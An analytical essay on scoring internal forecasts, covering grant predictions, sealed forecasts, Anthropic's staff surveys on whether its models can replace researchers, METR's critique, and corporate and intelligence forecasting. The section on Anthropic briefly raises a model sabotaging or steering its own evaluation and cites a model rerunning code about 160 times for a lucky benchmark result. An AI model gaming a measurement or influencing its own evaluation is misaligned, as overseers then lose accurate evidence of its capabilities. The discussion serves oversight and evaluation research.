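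That seems right for most predictions. An extra hour on each of the 2,850 would take one person more than a year and a half. But a few directly affect the decision to make a grant, and an extra hour on those could easily be worthwhile. The Brier score weights all predictions equally, so one about hiring an assistant counts as much as one about whether the whole project will work. Prieto suggested that investigators might spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy.

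He also acknowledged that by 2022 the predictions didn't seem to be getting more accurate, and that some staff saw little value in writing them because they had little connection to decisions. He particularly worried that once people cared about the score, they would choose and settle questions to improve it. An organisation therefore probably shouldn't use the scores in pay or promotion decisions while employees settle their own questions.

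### Publishing forecasts with each grant

Outsiders can check a record properly only if they can see the forecasts before the outcomes. GiveWell has come close to making this possible. In 2017, it described recording probabilities as an experiment and planned to publish only some of them (GiveWell, 2017). It now publishes its forecasts on each grant's page, so readers can count how many are still unsettled and ask why.

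GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that GiveWell made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had outcomes when it first reviewed them together. Like Open Philanthropy's staff, GiveWell's staff were somewhat too confident at both ends of the probability scale. Events they gave an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time, and events they thought likely happened a little less often than they expected.

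Many of GiveWell's problems were with deadlines. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its best estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but it had too little new data to update the estimate by then. GiveWell plans to check the prediction whenever the update is ready, which is useful for learning but changes the question. An auditable record would list the April forecast as cancelled and the later one as a separate entry.

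Publication can also affect what people write. Staff at Wageningen University, for instance, reviewed GiveWell's page about their grant before it went online. An investigator may hesitate to publish a 30% chance of success for a grantee they will have to work with for two years. An organisation can reduce this pressure by recording the forecast before the grantee sees the page and keeping any later change next to the original.

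### Asking the public the same questions

In October 2024 GiveWell began posting some of its questions on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Forecast With GiveWell* (2024) offered $3,500 in prizes for the best comments and barred GiveWell employees and their households from winning. The prizes rewarded reasoning, so they gave forecasters no incentive to exaggerate their probabilities.

The comments were useful to GiveWell. Three of its researchers judged each one without seeing who wrote it. The top comment described several ways in which a study of eyeglasses in Kenya and India could be biased. Another was a question about how boiling water and the seasons affect chlorine measurements, an issue GiveWell had hardly considered, according to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*.

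The series has produced little evidence about accuracy so far. One settled Metaculus question, which drew forecasts from 23 people, asked whether handing out chlorine in Sierra Leone would lead to a statistically significant rise in its use. The answer was yes, and the public had given it 89% while the question was open, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will GiveWell recommend grants of more than $5 million to support delivering chlorine* (2024). That gives a very good Brier score of 0.01, but the question was easy because free chlorine was likely to raise use by enough for the study to detect. GiveWell's *Wageningen University* (2024) explains that only about 8% of households used chlorine beforehand and that the study was large enough to detect a rise of 5 percentage points.

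The US aid cuts of 2025 provide a better comparison. In March of that year GiveWell asked its staff, outside experts and superforecasters how much money health programmes would receive, and it put similar questions on Metaculus. One question was about the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and was asking donors for $18 billion. Seven GiveWell staff expected it to raise 66% of that on average, and five outside experts expected 59%. The median forecast was 79% among five people on Metaculus and 83% among the superforecasters (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell also gave its notes and internal messages to the language model Claude, which forecast 82%.

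The Global Fund raised $12.64 billion, or 70%, according to the statement in Ground News' *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion*. The staff's forecast was the closest, at 4 points too low. Metaculus was 9 points too high and the superforecasters were 13 points too high, though the superforecasters' 80% range of 63% to 105% included the result.

The settlement date matters here too. Devex reported in *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* that donors had pledged that amount, or 63%, at the main event in November 2025. By 22 January the Global Fund had recorded $11.9 billion, which matches the staff forecast almost exactly. The staff forecast would have been the closest on any of the three dates, but its error would have ranged from almost nothing to 4 points.

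GiveWell's staff may have gained an advantage from talking to government and charity contacts, or they may just have been pessimistic in a bad year, since they predicted deeper cuts to US health aid than any other group. Staff and outside experts both expected Gavi, an international vaccine fund, to get 71% of the $11.9 billion it needed. The superforecasters predicted 92% and Metaculus 96%. A Devex headline put the shortfall at about $2.9 billion, which would mean Gavi got roughly 76%. Claude's forecast of 78% would then be the closest, followed by those of the staff and the experts. Both questions depended on many of the same donors, so the results are weak evidence that GiveWell's staff are better forecasters in general.

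GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid $144,000 for the superforecasters' answers to six questions, or $24,000 per question. On Metaculus, the questions on specific funding levels typically drew only three to eight forecasters, so the public median is a poor benchmark for judging staff.

### Delayed and sealed publication

GiveWell published these aid forecasts in May 2025, about two months after collecting them, and removed the names of its staff and the outside experts. Other organisations can also delay publication when a question is sensitive for only a short time. For example, an AI developer could publish its staff's forecasts of a model's launch date once the model is out. But readers have to trust that nobody changed or dropped a forecast during the delay.

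A sealed forecast removes much of the need for that trust. The organiser saves the question, probability and date in a file and adds a long random string of characters. A standard program such as SHA-256 then turns the file into a short code, called a hash. Changing one character would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. The organiser publishes the hash immediately and the file after the question settles. Anyone can then run the same program on the file and check that it produces the published hash.

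Without the random string, an outsider who knew the question's wording could work out the forecast by trying every whole-number probability from 1% to 99% until one produced the published hash.

An organisation that seals its forecasts can still cheat by choosing which files to open. It could seal one forecast of 5% and another of 95% for the same question, then reveal only the more accurate one. To prevent this, the organiser should number the forecasts, publish all the hashes on a fixed schedule, and account for each one later. If a company seals 100 forecasts and opens 80, readers will know that 20 are missing. A hash also can't show whether someone settled the question fairly, so the file should name who will settle it and what source they will use.

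Some forecasts, such as those that describe a weakness in a model's security, have to stay secret permanently. The organisation can show these to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of forecasts and their scores. The auditor should choose which forecasts to check, and the agreement should let the auditor publish the result even if the organisation dislikes it.

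## Staff estimates in AI developers' safety decisions

Anthropic used a staff survey to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its junior researchers. In spring 2026, METR spent two months checking the staff's estimates under a confidentiality agreement. The survey is probably the best-documented case of a developer relying on employees' opinions in a safety decision, because both Anthropic and an outside critic have written about it.

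### Why Anthropic asked its staff

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk stop working. Anthropic would then have to protect the model well against theft and write a detailed argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision.

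Anthropic (2025) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, did not cross the threshold. The decision took "careful judgment" for Claude Opus 4.5, and the automated tests were mostly no longer useful for Opus 4.6. These tests can only show that a model has not crossed the threshold, because a model that fails a research task clearly can't replace a researcher, but one that passes may still be unable to do the rest of the job.

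According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One test was to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of tools, but only 190-fold with the standard ones. It fell short on a few tasks, such as the hardest version of a time-series forecasting problem.

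Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the testing software, often in a hurry. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could influence its own evaluation this way, though it didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

Employees who use a model every day have a different kind of evidence. They may have seen it lose track of a large codebase, or stick to a plan despite new information that should have changed it. Anthropic thought measuring a model's effect on its own research might be cheaper and more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

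### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

Earlier surveys covered only heavy users of Claude. This time Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But people who use a model less also know less about it.

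Several of the five who said yes had given other answers that contradicted it, with some saying the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 out of 16 and concluded that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold.

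Checking odd answers is sensible, but Anthropic checked only those that implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 respondents may also have misread the question, perhaps by judging the model as it was and ignoring the three months of improvements. A conversation might have moved them towards a higher-risk answer. It would have been fairer to contact everyone, or a random few from each side, and to publish the counts from before and after the conversations, giving both equal weight.

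Anthropic also hadn't decided beforehand how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. It broadly expected a model at that level to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of its research, but it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as "many".

Although Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, it took much of the precaution that crossing it would have required. The model already had the required security, and Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The company had promised such reports when it released Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on subjective judgements like the one about Opus 4.6 to comply with its policy. It described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone". Taking precautions anyway is a good way to treat a staff estimate that could easily be wrong, at least when the precautions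 are fairly easy to take.

### How much disagreement 16 answers can hide

Even a unanimous no from 16 people leaves room for many colleagues to disagree. Suppose a share p of a large staff would say yes. The probability that 16 employees chosen at random all say no is (1 − p)^16, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

At 95% confidence, up to about 17% of the staff could think that the model meets the threshold. One of the 16 people surveyed never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and excluding that person raises the limit to 18%. Lowering it to 5% would require 59 people who all said no. Before the follow-up, five of the 16 said yes, which is consistent with about 11% to 59% of the staff saying yes.

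These ranges are too narrow, because Anthropic didn't choose the 16 employees at random and colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. They also describe how many employees would say yes, not how likely the model is to be able to do the job. If all 16 put that likelihood at 40%, each would have to answer "unlikely", and the result would still be 0 out of 16.

### METR's review

The survey also supports a broader claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models as of February. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, in AI or any other field, as "very low".

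METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the lack of credible reports that the model had automated much of any dangerous field of research after months on public sale. Evidence from public use is not available before a release, when a developer most needs an answer.

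METR's most serious criticism of the survey concerned the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who was almost certain that the model couldn't do the job gave the same answer as one who put the chance just under 50%. METR treated the small sample as a minor problem by comparison. That seems right, since asking 200 people would not have helped much if the lowest option was still "less than 50%".

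METR also doubted that employees can judge how much a model they have hardly used would improve with better tools. Its own experiments with software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work.

The form may have encouraged low answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and was introduced to employees as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was reasonable to mention the purpose, but that this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

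Two objections were about the argument built on the survey. The first was that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had assumed, without explicitly arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this assumption was probably true.

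METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. Free percentages are better because an organiser can average them and see how much they vary. People are not very good at telling 1% from 3%, but knowing whether someone meant 5% or 45% would have been valuable.

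The review also led to corrections. METR published two versions of it, one assessing the Risk Report as it stood and one taking into account the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR expected Anthropic to state that one respondent had never directly answered the main question, and to add the word "modest" to its report of employees' answers, because it had asked them about modest improvements to tools.

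Outsiders learned much of this only through METR. Anthropic had published the counts, a paraphrase of the main question, and a summary of what staff thought the model did badly. It privately gave METR the full list of questions, details of the follow-up, examples of the model's mistakes, and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR found that the private material made a low risk more plausible, but METR still needed the outside evidence to agree with the rating. Publishing the questionnaire would have done Anthropic little harm and would have let readers spot the problem with the lowest answer themselves.

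### Later models

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it released only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives the results in two short paragraphs.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
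| Thought it might within three months | 3, at over 50% | 4, at 50% |
| Follow-up | With all five | None |
| Main basis for the decision | The survey | The judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer |

The first answers were almost the same for both models, at 31% and 28%, although Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. Perhaps neither model was close to doing a researcher's job, or the second group judged more strictly. Employees may also expect more of a junior researcher as AI takes over the easy parts of the work. Surveys this small would miss even a fairly large change in opinion, so they are a poor way to track progress between models.

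Anthropic suspected that fewer respondents would answer yes after follow-up conversations, as had happened last time. That may be true, but it assumes that the first follow-up corrected mistakes without pressuring anyone.

The survey mattered less this time, partly because Anthropic had changed its threshold. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the test of whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. A poll about entry-level researchers can suggest that a model is well below this level, but it is little help in assessing a model that has passed it.

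Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold mainly because employees had used it extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. This was the Responsible Scaling Officer's own judgement, based on talking with staff and observing their research. Anthropic supported it with examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to try to get a lucky measurement.

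One well-informed officer may judge better than 18 people answering a survey. But outsiders have even less to check, and one person's judgement provides no spread of opinion to show how uncertain the company is. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to others, and held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic also introduced a statistical measure that combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic divided the recent period from the earlier one. Most of that range is above the doubling in the policy. To find out whether AI had caused the acceleration, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had worked without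 significant help from AI.

So the new measure still depended on staff testimony at the most important step. The researchers knew better than anyone how they had made their discoveries, but they may also have preferred to credit themselves. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail and kept the rest private because it considered the research details sensitive.

Staff had also claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or of a different kind. It acknowledged that this review was biased, because it had looked into only the positive claims and had not checked whether employees were overlooking other contributions.

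By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from automated research to "low", from "very low" in its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary by a security specialist, finds noticeably less conviction in the August rating and notes that the best task-based tests no longer distinguish between models. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. No benchmark can show how fast the company would have moved without AI, so estimating the speed-up still requires someone's judgement, whether or not it is collected through a survey.

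### What a fourfold gain might mean

Anthropic asks its staff to estimate how much more productive AI makes them. For Opus 4.6, the estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 employees answered, the 700% estimate contributed 44 percentage points of that mean. In another survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude for 60% of their work and being 50% more productive.

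For Mythos Preview, the average staff estimate was about fourfold, compared with having no AI. Anthropic used a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very high answers. For Opus 4.6, the ordinary mean corresponds to about 2.5 times, so the increase between the models may be larger than the difference between these averages.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, disputed what this number could mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where employees had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Learning that this was true would cut the author's median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3. The author's rough guess is that AI was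 making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast in this sense.

A much weaker reading is that the work employees did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week on meetings, planning and checking, which AI doesn't speed up, and ten hours using AI to write code that would have taken her 130 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would take 160 hours, so she can truthfully report a fourfold gain. But she would never have written most of that code by hand. If the useful part would have taken only 20 hours by hand, she could have done all her useful work in 50 hours without AI, so her real gain is 1.25 times.

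The two readings have very different consequences for safety. Redwood Research estimates the pace of AI research as

(speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, staff who work four times as fast speed up research by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Better research accounts for perhaps two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. Overall progress would then be

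2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.8

times as fast, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Staff who worked 1.55 times as fast would speed up progress by only about 18%.

Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress requires a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or a speed-up of about 40 times. Most of the difference could come from the exponent. The formula uses 0.55, but Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, the required speed-up falls to 3.7 times, so a true fourfold gain would already have doubled the pace of progress. At 0.3, it rises to 21 times. A requirement of 40 times implies an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below Redwood's range.

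Anthropic may have meant something weaker by "productivity", in which case its 40 and Redwood's 5.3 measure different things. Anthropic could clear up much of this just by publishing the wording of its question.

### Whether people can judge their own speed

Employees may not know the answer even when the question is clear. Developers in METR's trial thought that early-2025 AI tools had made them faster, but the tools had slowed them down. They overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

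Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make an error of the same size with much better tools. If they did, the median estimate of 2 for Opus 4.6 would fall to about 1.4, and the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview would fall to about 2.8. The Mythos Preview figure would still be well above Redwood's 1.55, so misjudged speed alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Redwood's author would also have to be right that many employees were answering a different question.

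In May, METR (2026) instead asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their answers averaged 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, probably because they had the earlier trial in mind. After looking at some respondents' public output, METR thought the highest estimates were probably exaggerated.

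METR can repeat the survey next March to see whether people report the gain of 2.5 times forecast for 2027, but that would only test whether they had predicted their future opinions. A developer that wants a forecast it can score should ask about something it can measure separately, such as how long a random sample of tasks will take with and without AI.

METR and Redwood disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR wanted a larger sample for the survey on replacing researchers. On productivity, Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand the term's different meanings and have thought about forecasting, even if they aren't typical. Their views would probably be more accurate, but people who choose to think about AI forecasting may share assumptions about how fast AI will improve. An organiser could survey both groups and publish the results separately. Redwood also suggests that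 a third party run the same survey at several AI companies, so that outsiders could compare the answers.

### Written duties to forecast

A developer's safety rules can also require it to anticipate what its future models will be able to do, since some safeguards take longer to build than the next model. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin intended to ensure that the company detected dangerous abilities before it had scaled up its models by that much. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this margin. It could not make such predictions confidently with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The admission is still on Anthropic's website, along with a comment that numerical predictions might become necessary later (Anthropic, 2026).

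Anthropic's current rules implicitly require some forecasting. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase.

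Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally improve AI in a year as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would, doubling the rate would improve it as much as an 81-fold increase. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic doesn't attach a probability or a date to the word "expect", so one employee could expect a doubling because she thinks it 51% likely within five years, while another might need to be 90% sure of it within one. The company could ask staff for the probability that its combined benchmark score will rise at least twice as fast in 2027 as it did over a fixed earlier period. It would have to choose that period first, because the result for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the dividing point it chose.

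A change of policy can also leave a forecast unresolved. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Later that month it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. It still asked staff whether Mythos Preview met the old threshold, but it no longer had to make a formal decision on that question. The forecast also had no numerical probability or deadline. If staff had recorded a 90% chance that a model would cross the old threshold by the end of 2026, Anthropic could have kept tracking that threshold to check the forecast and learned something about how well its employees predict the capabilities of their own models.

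Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked when they expect to reach the next risk tier. A company's answer would be more useful if it gave the dates by which it thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the tier, rather than a single date. If the company gave only one date and reached the tier six months early, nobody could say how wrong the forecast was. The 10% date matters most for safety, because safeguards have to be ready if progress is fast. Staff are well placed to estimate these dates, but their employer has a reason to prefer distant ones, which could postpone expensive work.

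A duty to forecast is also weak if nobody outside the company can see how it reached its answer. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, and since April its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

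## How accurate internal forecasts have been in firms and intelligence agencies

Outsiders can rarely score the staff estimates that AI developers use in safety decisions, because the questions are vague or the answers are private. The best records of scored internal forecasts come from company prediction markets and intelligence agencies, and none is mainly about AI. Most compare insiders with other insiders. Only the intelligence studies also compare insiders with the public, and people have often misquoted the result.

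### A staff crowd against staff experts

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence from companies. It analyses internal markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X", which a 2013 draft of the paper names as Koch Industries, an oil refiner and manufacturer. The draft covers 270 markets at Google, 149 at Ford and 1,345 at Koch. Cowgill was not a neutral judge of Google's market, because he had helped to start it and later received financial support from the company.

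Ford employed a specialist to forecast weekly car sales, which the company needs to estimate before it orders parts. The specialist issued each forecast 11 days before the week began, and very few of the traders in Ford's prediction market could see it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each forecast with the market's forecast from just before the specialist issued it.

Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare, so the researchers inferred forecasts from the answer options that staff experts had written for the traders. For example, before a market opened on the number of Gmail users, Gmail's product manager divided the possible totals into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The researchers took the midpoint of the middle range as the manager's forecast. Many of Koch's markets had a single threshold, which someone at the company had chosen as a fifty-fifty bet.

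| Company and topic | Staff expert's forecast | Sample | Market's mean squared error, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales | Official sales forecast | 6 models over 13 weeks | 74% |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges | 52 markets | 73% |
| Koch, economic figures | Ranges | 185 markets | 92% |
| Koch, economic figures | Single threshold | 296 markets | 91% |

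The markets had smaller errors in all four comparisons. But a 26% cut in squared error reduces the typical miss by only about 14%. Ford's result could also be luck, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the market and the forecaster were equally good. Luck is a much less likely explanation at Google and Koch, but their benchmark was weaker because a product manager writing answer options probably tried less hard than Ford's forecaster.

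Ford's forecaster also seems to have known things the traders didn't. Cowgill and Zitzewitz calculated which mix of the two forecasts best matched actual sales, and it gave the market's forecast a weight of 0.67 and the forecaster's 0.38. Combining the two would probably have given Ford more accurate forecasts than choosing one.

These comparisons don't show that employees forecast better than the public, because everyone in them worked for the company. Koch ran some markets on oil prices and the Dow Jones index, which outside traders price every day, but the researchers compared its traders only with benchmarks from inside Koch. The gains at Koch were small, at 8% to 9%. Nearly all its questions were about outside events, so employees may have had little private information to pool.

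### Where the prices went wrong

Koch's prices had almost no detectable bias. Google's were fairly well calibrated but tended to be too far from an even split between the possible answers. A price 30 points above an even split was, on average, about 7 points too high.

The main bias in Google's internal market was optimism about deadlines. Prices for finishing on time were about 24 points too high, after allowing for the market's other biases, so a price of 70% meant a probability closer to 45%. Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and many new employees, most of them straight from university, may have mistaken these goals for forecasts. Prices on outside news were too pessimistic.

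Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They bet more optimistically than other employees and made no more money. Long-serving engineers at headquarters bet less optimistically and did better. This suggests that an organisation asking about a deadline should include experienced staff from outside the project rather than rely only on the people who know it best.

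Google's biases faded over two and a half years until they had more or less disappeared. The same happened in Ford's sales markets within 13 weeks. Experienced traders bet against the biases, and people who did badly tended to stop trading. Koch's market was well calibrated from the start. It had 57 hand-picked traders who averaged about 220 trades each, and almost none of them left. An organisation starting a new programme without such a committed group should probably trust the early forecasts less than the later ones.

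Within a single Google market, however, the optimism grew as trading continued, from barely noticeable in the first few trades to about 16 points by the second hundred. This may be because employees traded most heavily on projects they cared about.

Ford's worst forecasts were about possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Employees bet on whether each feature would get enough interest from a focus group. Prices were about 11 points too high on average, and features priced near 50% seem never to have reached the required level of interest. Traders had little chance to learn from these errors because Ford changed the rules after about two weeks. The company said in 2011 that it had dropped the vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier because of trading in this market. Since prices tended to be too high, a low price was probably still a good reason to drop a feature, but a price near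 50% was a poor reason to keep one.

Hewlett-Packard and Intel ran smaller trials with the economist Charles Plott and his colleagues, in which employees forecast sales that both companies also forecast officially. Samotsvety noted that Hewlett-Packard's market beat the official forecasts. Intel's trial covered 46 combinations of product and period, compared with 78 at Ford. Trials this small can reveal a large advantage but may easily miss a modest one. Google, Ford and Koch set up their own markets, so their results may be a better guide than these experiments to what a company can achieve without researchers.

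Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which senior managers closed or restricted an internal prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a well-known debacle. Researchers mostly study markets that managers tolerated, so the published record may leave out some of the most useful forecasts.

### Forecasts in intelligence reports

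Intelligence analysts usually write their forecasts in words. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by Canadian analysts. Each probability phrase had a number attached. In examples Mandel gave in *Policy Options*, "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10.

The Canadian analysts were well calibrated and good at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Their miscalibration score was 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. Open Philanthropy's score was lower, at 0.004, but its staff gave probabilities much closer to 50% for most questions. The Canadians' errors were mostly underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions. An agency can partly correct underconfidence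 by attaching more extreme numbers to the same probability phrases, as Mandel suggests. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts. The researchers scored only the 2,013 (56%) whose wording they could convert into a number. These were again well calibrated but underconfident. Forecasts in the reports' main judgements were as good as the rest, which makes it less likely that analysts improved their scores by adding easy predictions. But nobody outside the agency forecast the same events, so neither study shows whether an outsider would have done as well.

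### An internal market against the reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared forecasts in US intelligence reports with those from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which was open only to cleared staff. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 reports on the market as questions. Specialists from several agencies had agreed on each report, and other analysts considered the reports high quality.

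The reports contained no percentages, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied, with one to four analysts per question. The researchers compared these estimates with the market price on the same day. On average, the market was 30 percentage points away from the outcome and the reports were 42 points away.

This measure can mislead, because it rewards anyone who gives low probabilities when few events happen. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who said 0% every time would have been only 18 points away on average. Stastny and Lehner found that the Brier score gave essentially the same result, however. Their calibration figures make it possible to split that score approximately into its parts:

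| | Reports | Internal market |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.047 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Brier score | about 0.22 | about 0.14 |

Better calibration accounts for roughly five-eighths of the market's advantage. Both sources gave probabilities that were far too high on average, but the reports were worse. Only one of the 29 events that the reports put at around 30% happened. The market's higher resolution came mostly from six events that it put above 80%, all of which happened. Its overall score was only slightly better than the 0.149 that someone would have got by giving every event an 18% chance, the rate at which the events happened, though nobody could have known that rate beforehand.

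The wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain the reports' poor calibration. The reports did no better on the 28 questions that kept their vague wording than on the other questions, which the researchers had made narrower than the original forecasts. For example, a report might warn of a growing risk of violence, while the narrower question asked about at least 100 deaths in one week.

Fresher news doesn't seem to explain much of the market's advantage, even though the researchers posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. That advantage was smallest for the questions with the longest delays, and when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, they closed only about a fifth of the gap.

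The bigger doubt is about the readers' estimates of the probabilities that the reports implied. For 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, estimates from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. In a commentary, *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) disputed the claim that the market was more accurate. He found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. The reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, depending on the reader. The best score, 0.145, is about as good as the market's, although the readers didn't all cover the same questions.

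The study gives an agency a good reason to put numbers in its reports, since a forecast is of little use if different readers infer different probabilities from it. It is weaker evidence that a market forecasts more accurately than expert analysts who state their own probabilities.

### The claim that outsiders beat analysts by 30%

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research arm, ran a public forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project won it with volunteers, the best of whom it called superforecasters. In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. The Washington Times repeated the figure in 2014, and *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper for the company that grew out of the project, put it at over 30%.

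For intelligence agencies, people usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence community's internal prediction market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method had an error score of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the internal market's 0.23.

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed this and other studies for the consultancy Arb Research. They point out that Goldstein and colleagues also tested other ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. The volunteers' prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, and the average of their forecasts was notably less accurate. The volunteers clearly outperformed the analysts only when an algorithm combined the volunteers' forecasts.

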